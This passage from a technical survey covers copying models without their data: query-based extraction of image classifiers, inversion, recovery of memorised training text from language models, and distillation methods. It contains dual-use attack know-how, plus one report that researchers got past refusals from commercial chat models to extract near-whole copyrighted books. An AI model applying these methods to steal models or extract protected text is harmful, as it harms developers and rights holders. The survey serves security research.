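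∇L(x) ≈ (1/m) Σᵢ d · [L(x + εuᵢ) − L(x)]/ε · uᵢ

Each uᵢ is a random direction of length 1, ε is the size of the shift, m is the number of directions, and d is the number of values in the image (32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 for CIFAR-10). For example, if a shift of 0.001 raises the disagreement from 0.500 to 0.503, the slope in that direction is 3. The copier has the generator's parameters, so it can do the rest of the calculation, from the pixels back to the generator, exactly.

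One direction out of 3,072 gives a very rough estimate, and more directions cost more queries. *MEGEX* (2021) gives the number of queries in one round of training as

B × (N_G × (m + 1) + N_C)

where B is the number of images in a batch, N_G the number of generator updates and N_C the number of student updates. Both methods use B = 256, N_G = 1 and N_C = 5. DFME tries one direction per image, which comes to 1,792 queries a round, and MAZE tries ten, which comes to 4,096. A budget of 20 million queries therefore pays for about 11,000 rounds of DFME but fewer than 5,000 of MAZE. MAZE reportedly failed to learn CIFAR-10 with a single direction. Truong and colleagues found that rough estimates were good enough and reduced the total number of queries.

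With 20 million queries, DFME produced a CIFAR-10 student with 88.1% accuracy, compared with about 96% for the teacher. With 30 million, the student reached 89.9%. Twenty million queries is 400 times the number of images in the CIFAR-10 training set. At a hypothetical price of $1 per thousand images, they would cost $20,000, and the service would almost certainly notice the traffic. The true total is higher, because these counts exclude the queries used to choose good settings, and the results seem to be sensitive to those settings.

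Methods that use the teacher's parameters can need just as many evaluations. The student in *Conditional Generative Data-free Knowledge Distillation* was trained on 128,000 synthetic images in each of 250 rounds, or 32 million in all. Someone who has the parameters pays only for computing time, whereas someone with only query access pays for every answer and risks detection.

A small amount of extra information can greatly reduce the number of queries a copier needs. *MAZE* includes a variant for a copier who has some of the original data, which needed between 2 and 24 times fewer queries and produced copies with 0.97 to 1.0 times the teacher's accuracy. Withholding every original image therefore greatly increased the number of queries needed, but didn't prevent copying. *MEGEX* considers services that explain their decisions by returning gradients, for instance to show which pixels mattered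 most. These give the copier exact gradients without extra queries, and reduce the queries per round to 6/7 of DFME's number and 3/8 of MAZE's.

### When the service returns only the top answer

Hard labels cause more trouble for gradient estimates than for ordinary distillation. If the teacher labels an image "cat", it will almost always still label it "cat" after a shift of 0.001. The measured change is then zero in every direction, so it can't be used to work out how to alter the image. Only images on the border between two classes would show a change. *CaBaGe* (2024) lists the number of queries and weak results with hard labels as main shortcomings of DFME.

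Later methods therefore get more of their guidance from the student, whose parameters the copier has. The student's predictions are poor at first, but the copier can get them without querying the teacher. *CaBaGe* describes two such methods. DFMS trains its generator to produce images that the student sorts into many different classes. IDEAL reduces the number of queries by sending the teacher only the generated images that the student classifies with the most confidence.

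Researchers have also studied in theory how many hard labels a copier needs. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022), which introduced the hard-label version of DFMS, cites work by Chandrasekaran and co-authors that treats copying as query synthesis, a form of learning in which the learner makes up examples and asks for their labels. The central quantity is the query complexity q(ε, δ), which usually denotes the number of queries after which the copy's error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. According to the 2022 paper, Chandrasekaran and co-authors prove that model stealing is inevitable, meaning that some number of queries is always enough.

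Choosing queries carefully can greatly reduce the number a copier needs. Suppose a teacher model takes one number between 0 and 1 and outputs "yes" if it is above a secret threshold. The copier queries 0.5, then the midpoint of whichever half must contain the threshold, and so on. Ten queries locate the threshold to within 1/1,024. With inputs chosen at random, the copier would need about 2,000 queries for similar precision.

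An image classifier has millions of parameters instead of one threshold, and no comparable shortcut is known. A proof that some number of queries is enough has little practical use to a copier if that number is a trillion. The hard-label paper had to determine by experiment how many queries its own method needed.

### Borrowing a generator that has already seen photographs

DFME uses much of its query budget early in training, when its generator's images are still close to noise. *DiMEx* (2026) calls this the cold-start problem. A pretrained generator avoids it because its images look like photographs from the start.

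Recent work mostly uses diffusion models, which learn from huge collections of pictures to turn noise into a realistic image in many small steps, often following a written description. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025), the copier prompts Stable Diffusion, a publicly available model, for images, sends each one to the teacher once, and records the top answer as a hard label. The student then trains on the labeled images. The copier doesn't estimate gradients or repeat queries, so the query budget equals the number of images.

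*DiMEx* chooses its images using Bayesian optimisation, a technique that uses the results so far to decide what to try next. It searches the compact codes from which a diffusion model builds its pictures. To limit cost and the chance of detection, it assumes a budget typically below 100,000 queries, less than 1/200 of DFME's 20 million. The attack has to work within this limit, which doesn't by itself imply a copy as accurate as DFME's.

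A pretrained generator helps more when the task is harder. *PRISM* (2025) compares diffusion-based methods with inversion on several subsets of ImageNet. With ten classes, the two did about equally well. With 100 or 1,000, the diffusion-based methods were clearly better, and in several settings PRISM's students beat students trained on the real images. Older generators didn't have this advantage. Yin and colleagues also tried BigGAN, which was trained on ImageNet itself. A student trained on BigGAN's images reached only 64.0% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for one trained on DeepInversion's images for the same number of passes.

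A method that generates its inputs with a diffusion model can fairly be called data-free only in the weakest of the senses set out earlier, that the copier lacks the teacher's own dataset. *DiMEx* uses the term to mean that the copier has neither the teacher's training data nor similar images to use in its place. The copier meets that definition, and every input is artificial. But the diffusion model learned what a dog looks like from real photographs of dogs, so the copier indirectly uses a large collection of related natural images.

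Scarce data still gives a classifier some protection against copying. A public image generator can draw dogs and lorries because photographs of them are common, but it may not be able to produce suitable images for copying a classifier that recognises a rare disease from an unusual kind of scan. The copier would then have to use methods that start from noise, which need far more queries.

Substitute images from unrelated classes may be enough for some tasks. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* includes results for Black-Box Ripper, an earlier method that needs the teacher's probabilities. Its substitute data came from CIFAR-100 classes unrelated to the teacher's ten. The students scored 76.5% and 77.9%, against 82.5% for the teacher. Fang and colleagues' street scenes did much worse, perhaps because city streets have less in common with CIFAR-10 than small pictures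 of single objects do.

### More classes, larger images and newer teachers

Classifiers trained on CIFAR have been copied almost perfectly, but others may be harder to copy. Lyu and colleagues tested one method, which had access to the teacher's parameters, on four datasets.

| Dataset | Classes | Image width in pixels | Teacher | Student without data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32 | 95.70% | 95.52% |
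| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 32 | 77.94% | 77.70% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 64 | 66.44% | 64.43% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 224 | 75.45% | 69.34% |

The gap widens from 0.2 points to about 6. Going from 10 to 100 classes at the same image size made almost no difference, so the number of classes alone doesn't seem to be the obstacle, at least up to 100.

Progress on the full ImageNet has been slower than a comparison of recent papers might suggest. Lyu and colleagues list DeepInversion, a method from 2019, at 68.00% accuracy, which matches its shorter run. Its longer run reached 73.8%, which is higher than the 69.34% they report for their own method. That run finished 3.5 points below its teacher, while theirs finished 6 points below. The teachers and training schedules differ, so the comparison isn't fair, but DeepInversion still compares well when given enough computing time.

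Larger images should be even harder for a copier with only query access. A 224-by-224 color image has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR image, so a gradient estimate from one random direction covers an even smaller share of the possible changes. This is one reason to expect pretrained generators to matter more in attacks on realistic services than the CIFAR results suggest.

The design of the teacher can matter as much as the size of the task. Many newer classifiers, including vision transformers, use layer normalisation, which adjusts each image separately and stores no running statistics. Without those statistics, the penalty that made DeepInversion work has nothing to compare the synthetic images with. He, Chu and colleagues measured the effect in *Beyond Statistical Priors* (2026) on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. In the table below, only the ResNet teacher has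 batch normalisation, and each student is a smaller network of the same family as its teacher.

| Teacher's family | Teacher | Student on real data | Best earlier data-free method | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 85.92% | 84.72% | 78.60% | 83.08% |
| ConvNeXt | 88.98% | 86.27% | 39.50% | 83.40% |
| Vision transformer | 85.06% | 83.20% | 39.30% | 71.16% |
| Swin transformer | 90.83% | 88.30% | 29.76% | 71.00% |

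Earlier methods lost about half their accuracy or more when a model had no stored batch normalisation statistics. So for a while, developers who released models without batch normalisation accidentally gained some protection. Removing the statistics doesn't directly affect query-only methods such as DFME, which couldn't read them anyway.

To find a replacement for the stored statistics, He and colleagues tested which ones helped most by matching those from one part of the network at a time. Matching the early parts, which respond to colours and textures, barely helped. Matching the deepest part, which responds to whole objects, worked almost as well as matching all the parts together. They concluded that the stored statistics had helped mainly by indicating what kinds of object the images should contain, and that a copier could get this information elsewhere.

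Their method uses three substitutes. First, a language model, DeepSeek-V4, writes 200 short captions for each class from the class name alone, and a text encoder turns these into numbers that steer the generator. The second substitute is a reward for images in which the evidence for the class lies near the centre, where photographers usually put their subject. Third, during distillation, the student learns to match both the teacher's answer and where in the image the teacher finds its evidence.

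The captions again raise the question of whether the method is data-free, because the text encoder was trained on other people's data. But most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 came from the two location techniques. With a vision transformer as the teacher, they raised the score of a basic version of the method from 82.45% to 92.69% without any text, and the captions added another 1.2 points. The captions may matter more when there are more classes to describe.

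The assumption about the centre is informative. When He and colleagues reversed it, so that the evidence for each class had to lie near the edges, average accuracy over three pairs of models fell from 94.29% to 90.67%. This kind of assumption is easy to make about photographs of animals and vehicles, but it would help much less with satellite images or tissue slides, where the important detail can be anywhere. Someone copying a model without its data might not know what to assume instead.

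## How much of the training data can be recovered from a model

The synthetic images in the last section only had to be useful for training a student. Recovering the original dataset is more ambitious and would defeat secrecy more completely, because anyone who recovered the photographs or documents could train any model on them. The two main methods are inversion, which copiers use to make training images but can also use to try to reconstruct the private data, and extraction, which gets a language model to write out passages it has memorised.

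### Why inversion produces averages

In a well-known early demonstration in 2015, Fredrikson and co-authors attacked a face-recognition model that returned a confidence score for each person it could name. They adjusted an image to raise the score for a chosen name, which produced a blurred but recognisable face. It helped that each class was a single person, because an average of one person's photographs still looks like that person. For a class made up of thousands of different cats, the average wouldn't be a picture of any cat in the dataset.

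Inversion tends towards averages because a class score rewards whatever the members of the class have in common. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, work through a case simple enough to solve exactly. They take a linear classifier, trained to minimise squared error on features that have been rescaled so that they are uncorrelated and equally strong. Its weights are

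w = E[y φ(x)]

Here φ(x) is the list of features of example x, y is its label, and E is the average over the training data. If y is 1 for cats and 0 for everything else, w is proportional to the average features of a cat. Suppose the dataset has two cats, with features (1, 3) and (3, 1). Their average is (2, 2), which is also the average of (0, 4) and (4, 0). Someone who knows only the average can't tell which pair was in the dataset.

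Deep networks store more than an average, but simple inversion produces even less recognisable pictures from them. When Zheng and colleagues inverted ResNet-18, a common image classifier, the result looked like random noise, although the model classified it with high confidence. Clearer pictures require extra information, such as the batch-normalisation statistics described earlier or a generator trained on similar photographs. With a generator, some of the detail may come from the generator's training data rather than the private dataset.

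Even unrecognisable images can reveal which class a developer has made a model forget. Zheng and colleagues optimised noise towards each of the ten classes in turn and recorded the model's confidence in the result, which was noticeably lower for a forgotten class. The attacker needs only the model after unlearning. When the attacker had access to the parameters and the model had forgotten one class, the attack correctly sorted about 98.5% of classes into forgotten and remembered, averaged over four image datasets and five unlearning methods.

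The scoring makes the attack look more successful than it is. When the model has forgotten one of the ten classes, an attacker who always answers that it has forgotten nothing would score 90%, while the attack scored about 77% with query access alone. With three forgotten classes, the same answer would score 70%, and the attack scored about 76% with queries and 91% with the parameters. The results with parameter access are still convincing. They also hold for models retrained from scratch without the forgotten class, so an attacker can learn the subject of deleted data even from a model that retains none of it.

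### Finding substitutes for the training data

Inversion is harder with text. A program can make a pixel slightly brighter, but there is nothing halfway between two words, so it can't improve a sentence in small steps. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) searches existing text instead.

Their attacker has an open-weight model from before and after fine-tuning, which is realistic because developers often release both versions. The difference between the two sets of parameters, θ₁ − θ₀, is the combined effect of the secret fine-tuning data. The attacker looks for a set B of public documents that would have pushed the parameters in the same direction, by making this sum as large as possible:

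Σ u(x) · (θ₁ − θ₀), over all documents x in B

Here u(x) is the change that one training step on document x would make to the parameters. Suppose fine-tuning raised one parameter by 2 and another by 1. A document that would raise them by 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.5. One that would lower the first by 0.1 and raise the second by 0.1 scores −0.1. Taking the highest-scoring documents gave a very repetitive set, so the method chooses documents one at a time, taking into account those already chosen.

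In one test, GPT-2, a small early language model, was fine-tuned on the secret data to sort news stories into four topics. The method chose 1,000 passages from a pool of 10,000 from Wikipedia, and the fine-tuned model labelled them. A new model trained on these passages reached 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for randomly chosen passages and 88% for the real news stories. The method did less well on a task with fourteen classes, where it reached 60%, compared with 40% for random passages and 88% for the real data.

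The chosen passages were hardly more similar to the secret news stories than random passages were. Their measured distance from the secret dataset was 1.07, compared with 1.11 for random passages, whereas for a sample of the real data it would be about 0.69. The attacker therefore gets a working replacement for the dataset without recovering any of it, which may be enough to copy a capability. However, the pool has to be suitable, because when it consisted of film reviews, accuracy on the news task was only 36%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

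### Getting memorised text back

Carlini and co-authors showed in 2021 that extraction can recover training text word for word from language models. The usual test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from a known training document and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. A match of that length, about 38 words, is extremely unlikely to occur by chance. Nasr and co-authors reported in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) that leading base models had all memorised a significant amount of text. Training a model to behave as a chatbot made extraction harder but didn't prevent it.

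More recent work has recovered nearly whole books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words in the right order. Given the opening words of the first *Harry Potter* novel, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text and reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the book, at a cost of $2.44 and $8.16 respectively. The other two models refused at first. After the researchers got past the refusals, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of the book and GPT-4.1 reproduced 4.0%.

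These are the extreme cases. Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, even though the researchers had mostly picked books that an open-weight model was known to have memorised heavily. As a check, they tried a novel published after all four models' training data ended, and recovered nothing.

A chat model can have memorised much more text than it reproduces. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, compared two versions of Llama-3.1-405B, an open-weight model. The base version reproduced up to 92% of the words in a book, while the version trained to follow instructions reproduced between 10.5% and 24.5%. Further fine-tuning brought back most of the text, so the instruction training had only suppressed it. Their measure is far more lenient than the one Ahmed and colleagues use, because it counts any matching run of five words or more. In their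 main experiments on commercial models, about three quarters of the matched words were in runs of fewer than ten words.

Developers might also want to protect the data used after pre-training, such as worked maths problems and model answers to users' requests, which is often more valuable than novels because it takes skilled people to collect. *Extracting alignment data in open models* tests whether this data can be recovered from OLMo 2, whose developers have published their training sets. The researchers gave the model only the markers that open a conversation, generated a million samples, and searched the published data for the closest match to each.

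A count of matching characters found almost no copies. In one sample, however, the model reproduced a maths problem and its solution but changed some of the multiple-choice options. That sample scored 0.70 for matching characters, below the usual cut-off of 0.9 for a copy, and 0.99 for similarity in meaning. The researchers estimate that character matching misses at least nine tenths of the training data that can be recovered.

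A fresh copy of the smaller OLMo 2 base model, trained on about 930,000 generated samples, scored 78% on school mathematics, compared with 74% for a model trained on the original data. It scored about the same as that model on a broad test of knowledge, at 61%, but did worse at following precise instructions, at 50% against 66%. This is a strong result for data-free copying, but it doesn't show how much the recited examples contributed, since new problems of the same kind might have worked just as well. The method also requires control over the hidden markers in a conversation, which commercial services don't normally give their users.

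### What makes a passage recoverable

A model can memorise only a limited amount of data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. With ordinary text, models memorised until they reached capacity, then memorised less as they began to learn general patterns. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 could hold about 6 gigabytes, while its pre-training data takes up 22.4 terabytes, nearly 4,000 times as much. Text can't be compressed by anywhere near that factor. A fine-tuning dataset may be smaller than a gigabyte, so a model could in principle memorise all of it.

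Storing facts also uses up a model's capacity. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

Larger models memorise more. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Pythia models on the same million passages of web text. The 12-billion-parameter model memorised 0.33% of the passages, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model memorised 0.17%. The larger model memorised about 80% of the passages that the smaller one did.

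Repetition also strongly affects how much can be recovered. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues found that the number of ratings a book had on Goodreads correlated at 0.70 with how much of it the models could reproduce. Popular books are widely quoted and copied online. OLMo 2 was most likely to reproduce samples that resembled material from earlier stages of training or appeared in several versions.

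Borkar and colleagues studied memorised passages from a dataset that contained no duplicates, so repetition can't explain why they were memorised. The passages were unusually predictable, and a standard compression program could shrink them much further than others. Distinctive text is easier to recognise when a model produces it, but it takes more capacity to store, so a model is less likely to memorise it after training on it only a few times. An unusual document that appears once in a huge dataset is therefore fairly safe from extraction, unless the model is very large or trains on it many times.

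Models from different developers don't always memorise the same things. Borkar and colleagues trained Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 models on identical data and found no overlap in the passages they memorised. But the three commercial models that Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues tested had memorised largely the same books, with correlations of at least 0.90. This is probably because a famous book appears so often in training data that any large model will memorise it, while small differences between models determine which passages they memorise from a single copy.

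### Losing the text but keeping the skill

Someone copying a capability doesn't need the original text if a student model can learn the skill from a teacher model without it. Borkar and colleagues tested this by distilling a 12-billion-parameter teacher into a 1.4-billion-parameter student. For comparison, they trained a model of the student's size directly on the data. The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that the comparison model had not, and the student memorised only 18 of them. When the student trained on text generated by the teacher instead of the teacher's probabilities, the number rose to 50.

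The student also predicted new text better than the comparison model did, but the margin depended on the model family. On perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, the OLMo-2 student closed 78% of the gap between the comparison model and the teacher. The Pythia student, the one that picked up 18 passages, closed only about 19%. The experiment wasn't data-free, since the student trained on the same passages as the teacher. But it suggests that a copier who distils a model will usually get few of its memorised records, even with the original documents as inputs.

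The split between text and skill can also appear within a single model. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026), Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues trained two Pythia models further on text they had generated themselves. They tested the models for memorised text before and after this training, using the openings of 40,000 documents from the original training data. These are the results at the higher of two training speeds.

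| Model | Passages of ordinary text recovered | Passages of code recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 184, falling to almost none | 1,900, falling to 950 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | 540, falling to 34 | 2,660, falling to 1,390 |

The paper's headline figure is a fall of over 95% in memorised passages, with benchmark performance maintained or improved. Memorised passages of ordinary text fell by about 97% in the smaller model and 94% in the larger one, but those of code fell only by half. Because most of the memorised passages were code, the total fell by only about 55% in each model. The larger model improved on general benchmarks, by about 2.5 points on a set of school science questions, but the smaller model's gains faded as training went on. At the lower training speed, the larger model's memorisation and benchmark performance barely changed.

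The test also counted only exact matches, a criterion that missed most of the recoverable material in OLMo 2. Still, Alemohammad and colleagues found that the models also assigned a lower probability to the true continuations, so the text hadn't just fallen short of an exact match.

Neither experiment measured what happened to specialised facts, which matter most in hazardous subjects. A model can lose the ability to repeat a sentence stating a chemical's boiling point and still give the right temperature, because it may have learned the fact from several differently worded sources. A test for memorised sentences would not detect that knowledge, and a general benchmark with no questions about the chemical might not either.

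## What a language model passes on through text it writes itself

A language model takes in text and returns text, so it can write the questions used to copy it as well as the answers. This saves the person copying it most of the work of writing questions. Someone copying an image classifier, by contrast, needs a separate source of pictures, because the classifier only returns labels.

The copier still has to prompt the model, and researchers have tried prompts ranging from random words to questions that match the student's mistakes. Better-informed prompts usually produce better students, but they depend more on real examples of the subject, which a data-free copier may not have.

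### Random words

In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019), Krishna, Tomar and colleagues copied versions of BERT, an early language model. Each teacher had been fine-tuned for one task, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. They queried the teachers with words drawn at random from a Wikipedia vocabulary, adding a little structure where the task needed it. For question answering, they wrote a passage of random words, then made a "question" by picking words from the passage, putting a word such as "what" first and adding a question mark. The student was another BERT model, trained on the teacher's answers to this gibberish.

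The number of queries matched the size of each teacher's training set. The question-answering scores measure how much the words in an answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

| Task | Teacher | Student, random words | Student, Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentence | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Finding an answer in a passage | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
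| Yes/no questions about a passage | 76.1% | Training failed | 66.8% |

The copies in the first three rows cost between about $60 and $390 each. Hiding the teacher's probabilities gave almost no protection, since a student that saw only the top answers to the Wikipedia queries scored 91.3% on the first task. The teacher's ability to answer yes/no questions was much harder to copy. Always giving the more common answer would score 62.1%, and 50 times as many queries raised the student's score only to 72.7%.

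The students got most of their grasp of language from their own pre-training. Krishna and colleagues also trained a small network whose only pre-trained part was its word representations. It scored 79.5 on question answering after learning from real questions with the teacher's answers, but only 55.9 after learning from random words. The random words seem to have worked mainly by showing a capable student which task to perform. Even the successful students weren't faithful copies. On new random-word questions, the question-answering student's answers had an overlap score of only 50.5 with the teacher's.

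### An empty prompt or a few examples

Chat models can write much better questions than these. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model had learned from conversations in this format, so it continued with a question a user might ask. The researchers then sent the question back as a normal user message and recorded the answer. They collected 4 million pairs, which cost $0.12 per thousand with the smaller model and $1.10 with the larger.

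Researchers trained the Llama-3-8B base model on 300,000 conversations written by a larger model, then compared this student with Meta's own chat version of the same base model, which Meta had trained on more than 10 million examples. When a GPT model judged which of two answers was better, the student won 52% of the comparisons, after a correction for length. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the student scored 47.9%, against 71.7% for Meta's version. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) warns about such gaps, arguing that a matching score on one measure doesn't show that a student kept the teacher's other capabilities.

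The cause was probably the mix of generated questions, since more than half asked for information and few required reasoning. A copier can steer the model, for instance by describing it as a maths assistant before the marker. When Xu and colleagues added 150,000 examples of maths, code and reasoning, the score rose to 63.1%. An empty prompt therefore mostly produces the kinds of questions the model's users tend to ask. Less than 1% of the conversations contained potentially harmful material, so using an empty prompt would be a slow way to collect hazardous knowledge, even from a model that didn't refuse.

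A base model can imitate examples, though it has no chat format to exploit. For *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) wrote 175 tasks by hand. They had GPT-3 write more by showing it eight tasks at a time, six of their own and two that it had written earlier. They removed near-duplicates and obvious failures, then trained GPT-3 itself on the remaining 52,445 instructions. Its score on 119 unfamiliar tasks rose from 6.8 to 39.9, almost as high as the 40.8 of a version that OpenAI had trained with private user data and human labels.

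In a sample of 200 examples from this training data, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were correct. GPT-3 wrote all the answers itself, so it can hardly have learned many new facts from them. Before the training, it usually responded to instructions with irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point. The training mostly taught it to carry out instructions.

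### Prompts aimed at the student's weaknesses

Later methods use the student to decide what the teacher should write about. Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, start with a set of real questions, which the student answers. They then measure how unsure the student was:

L = −(1/n) Σⱼ ln p(yⱼ)

Here p(yⱼ) is the probability the student gave to token j of its own answer, and n is the number of tokens. L is about 0.11 if the student gave every token a probability of 0.9, and about 0.69 if it gave every token a probability of 0.5. In each round, the teacher wrote and answered new questions modelled on the 1,000 with the highest L, and the student trained on the results. Choosing questions at random required 33% to 100% more examples to reach the same accuracy on four sets of maths and logic problems. Asking a large model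 to judge which questions were hard cost far more and generally worked less well.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pedagogically-Inspired Data Synthesis for Language Model Knowledge Distillation*, plan a whole course. They divide a subject into topics and measure the student's relative shortfall on each one:

Δ = (teacher's score − student's score) / teacher's score

If the teacher scores 80% on quadratic equations and the student 40%, Δ is 0.5. The method treats anything above 0.3 as a gap. It teaches the skills with the most important gaps, prerequisites first, and moves on only when the student reaches 90% of the teacher's score.

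With OpenAI's o1 as the teacher, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 37.2% to 55.8% on GSM8K and from 22.5% to 40.6% on a set of programming problems. The same student reached only 43.7% and 25.6% with data made in the style of Self-Instruct.

Both methods start from real questions with answers, and the quality of these examples matters a great deal. With the roughly 3,000 examples that He, Chen and colleagues normally used, the student scored 6.3% on a set of competition maths problems. Using 3,000 examples from a better public dataset raised the score to 27.5%, while expanding the original set to 9,000 with synthetic examples raised it only to 11.8%. Good public data on a subject is therefore valuable even to a copier whose teacher writes nearly all the training text. Such data is plentiful for school maths, but much less so for many specialised subjects.

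### Letting the student write and the teacher score

A student normally trains only on text from the teacher, whether it learns from the text alone or from the teacher's logits as well. If the student tends to make a mistake in the second line of a long calculation, it gets little practice in recovering from it, because the teacher's solutions rarely contain that mistake.

On-policy distillation addresses this problem by having the student write the answer while the teacher supplies its probabilities at each token. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, this turns distillation into a form of reinforcement learning, with the teacher providing the reward. A common version combines this with ordinary distillation. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*, give its loss as

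L = (1 − λ) E[D(y), y from the dataset] + λ E[D(y), y from the student]

D(y) is the average divergence between teacher and student over the tokens of text y, E is an average over many texts, and λ is the weight on text written by the student. Liu, Ma and colleagues set λ to 0.5.

The result also depends on the direction of the divergence. Suppose the teacher gives two good wordings a probability of 0.5 each, and the student gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The usual KL(teacher‖student) is about 1.61, because the student gives very little probability to a wording the teacher often produces. The reverse, KL(student‖teacher), is only about 0.64. Training on the reverse divergence therefore lets a small student concentrate its probability on one good answer instead of spreading it over everything the teacher might write.

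On-policy distillation normally requires the teacher's token probabilities, but *Communicative On-Policy Distillation (2026)* works with a teacher that returns only text. The student asks the teacher for advice during long tasks, and training then scores the student's own attempts against the responses it gave with that advice. Tested without advice, the student scored 59.8. A student that only imitated the advised responses scored 55.4, and one that got advice but no distillation scored 47.5.

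A stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that a strong teacher's reasoning may be too long or complicated for a small student. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models (2026)*, a teacher with lower benchmark scores produced a better student than a higher-scoring one, apparently because its choice of tokens was closer to the student's. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation (2026)* concludes that the best teacher is ahead of the student, but not too far ahead for the student to learn from it. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective (2026)* found this mismatch between teacher and student in only two of ten tasks in one set of comparisons, though on some tasks distillation left students worse than before.

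### New ability or better use of an old one

A student model that scores higher after distillation may have gained an ability it lacked, or it may have become better at using one it already had. The difference matters for containing dangerous capabilities, because if distillation only strengthens existing abilities, a model that never learned a subject can gain little from a teacher that did.

A single score can't distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose a model solves a problem on 5% of attempts. Its chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If distillation raises its success rate to 60%, the model is far more useful, but it could already find the solution. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge (2026)* cites studies in which models, given enough attempts, matched or beat versions of themselves trained with on-policy distillation.

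Alemohammad and colleagues tested amplification in the same paper that measured the loss of memorised text. They gave base models only the token that marks the start of a text and let them write whatever came next. They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 5 million tokens of its own writing, with no prompts, checks or rewards. It improved on science questions and on a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, and made smaller gains in programming. On the maths test GSM8K, the largest improvement appeared early and then faded. Training on the same amount of ordinary public text produced no such gains in maths or programming.

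This student's own text helped it most, followed by text from Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model from the same series. Text from Qwen3-8B, a more capable model with a different training recipe, was worse, and text from LLaMA-3.2-1B was the worst and often did harm. Qwen's text helped a LLaMA student no more than LLaMA's own text did, so it wasn't simply better in general. Training on its own text didn't improve the LLaMA student's maths and made its programming worse, which suggests that self-training can't supply an ability the model doesn't already have.

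Alemohammad and colleagues checked two other explanations. Samples that resembled GSM8K problems helped no more than samples that didn't. The text's likelihood under the student didn't explain the results either. At the highest sampling temperature, Qwen's and LLaMA's texts had almost the same average loss under the student, 9.10 and 9.01 per token, but only Qwen's helped. The researchers suggest that texts from related models push the student's parameters in more useful directions, but they didn't measure this.

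A model's own text can't give it new information about the world. If the model samples text y at its normal probabilities p(y), the training steps even cancel out on average:

Σ p(y) ∇ln p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = 0

This is because the probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1. Any improvement must come from the particular sample, from repeating it (40 times in this case), or from altering the sampling. These gains are therefore good evidence of amplification.

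The comparison between sources is much weaker evidence that students can't learn anything from the model that wrote the text. A loss of 9.1 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 9,000 per token, so much of the text was probably close to nonsense. A larger model's knowledge of algebra is unlikely to show up in 5 million tokens of such text. The students in the main tests were also very small.

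Prompted answers transfer more easily between model families. Xu and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen1.5-4B on conversations written by Llama, and the resulting model beat Qwen's official chat version in 68% of comparisons. The Qwen student that learned from o1 also had a teacher from another family. A poor match between teacher and student may therefore matter less when the text contains clear questions and good answers.

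Experiments with stronger teachers provide better evidence that a student gains capabilities from its teacher. Liu, Ma and colleagues gave teacher and student the same data, up to 939,000 instructions with responses. Distillation from a 70-billion-parameter Llama teacher beat ordinary fine-tuning when there were fewer than about 80,000 examples. The gain was up to 5 points with 10,000 examples. With the full dataset, an 8-billion-parameter student averaged 51.5 with distillation and 51.6 without it.

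The researchers' explanation is that the student had already learned from the data most of what this teacher could add. But the teacher averaged 66.4, so the student's size or the method must also have limited its performance. Replacing the teacher with one that had much broader training still raised the student's score by about 4 points, even with all the data available.

Distillation helped more where real data was scarce. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, a 1-billion-parameter student scored 26.7% after fine-tuning on about 1,100 real questions. Distilling on those questions raised its score to 38.1%, and adding 100,000 questions written and answered by 70-billion-parameter models raised it to 70.3%. Guessing on four-choice questions gives 25%, so part of the improvement may have come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. An 8-billion-parameter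 student gained less, rising from 78.0% to 85.7%.

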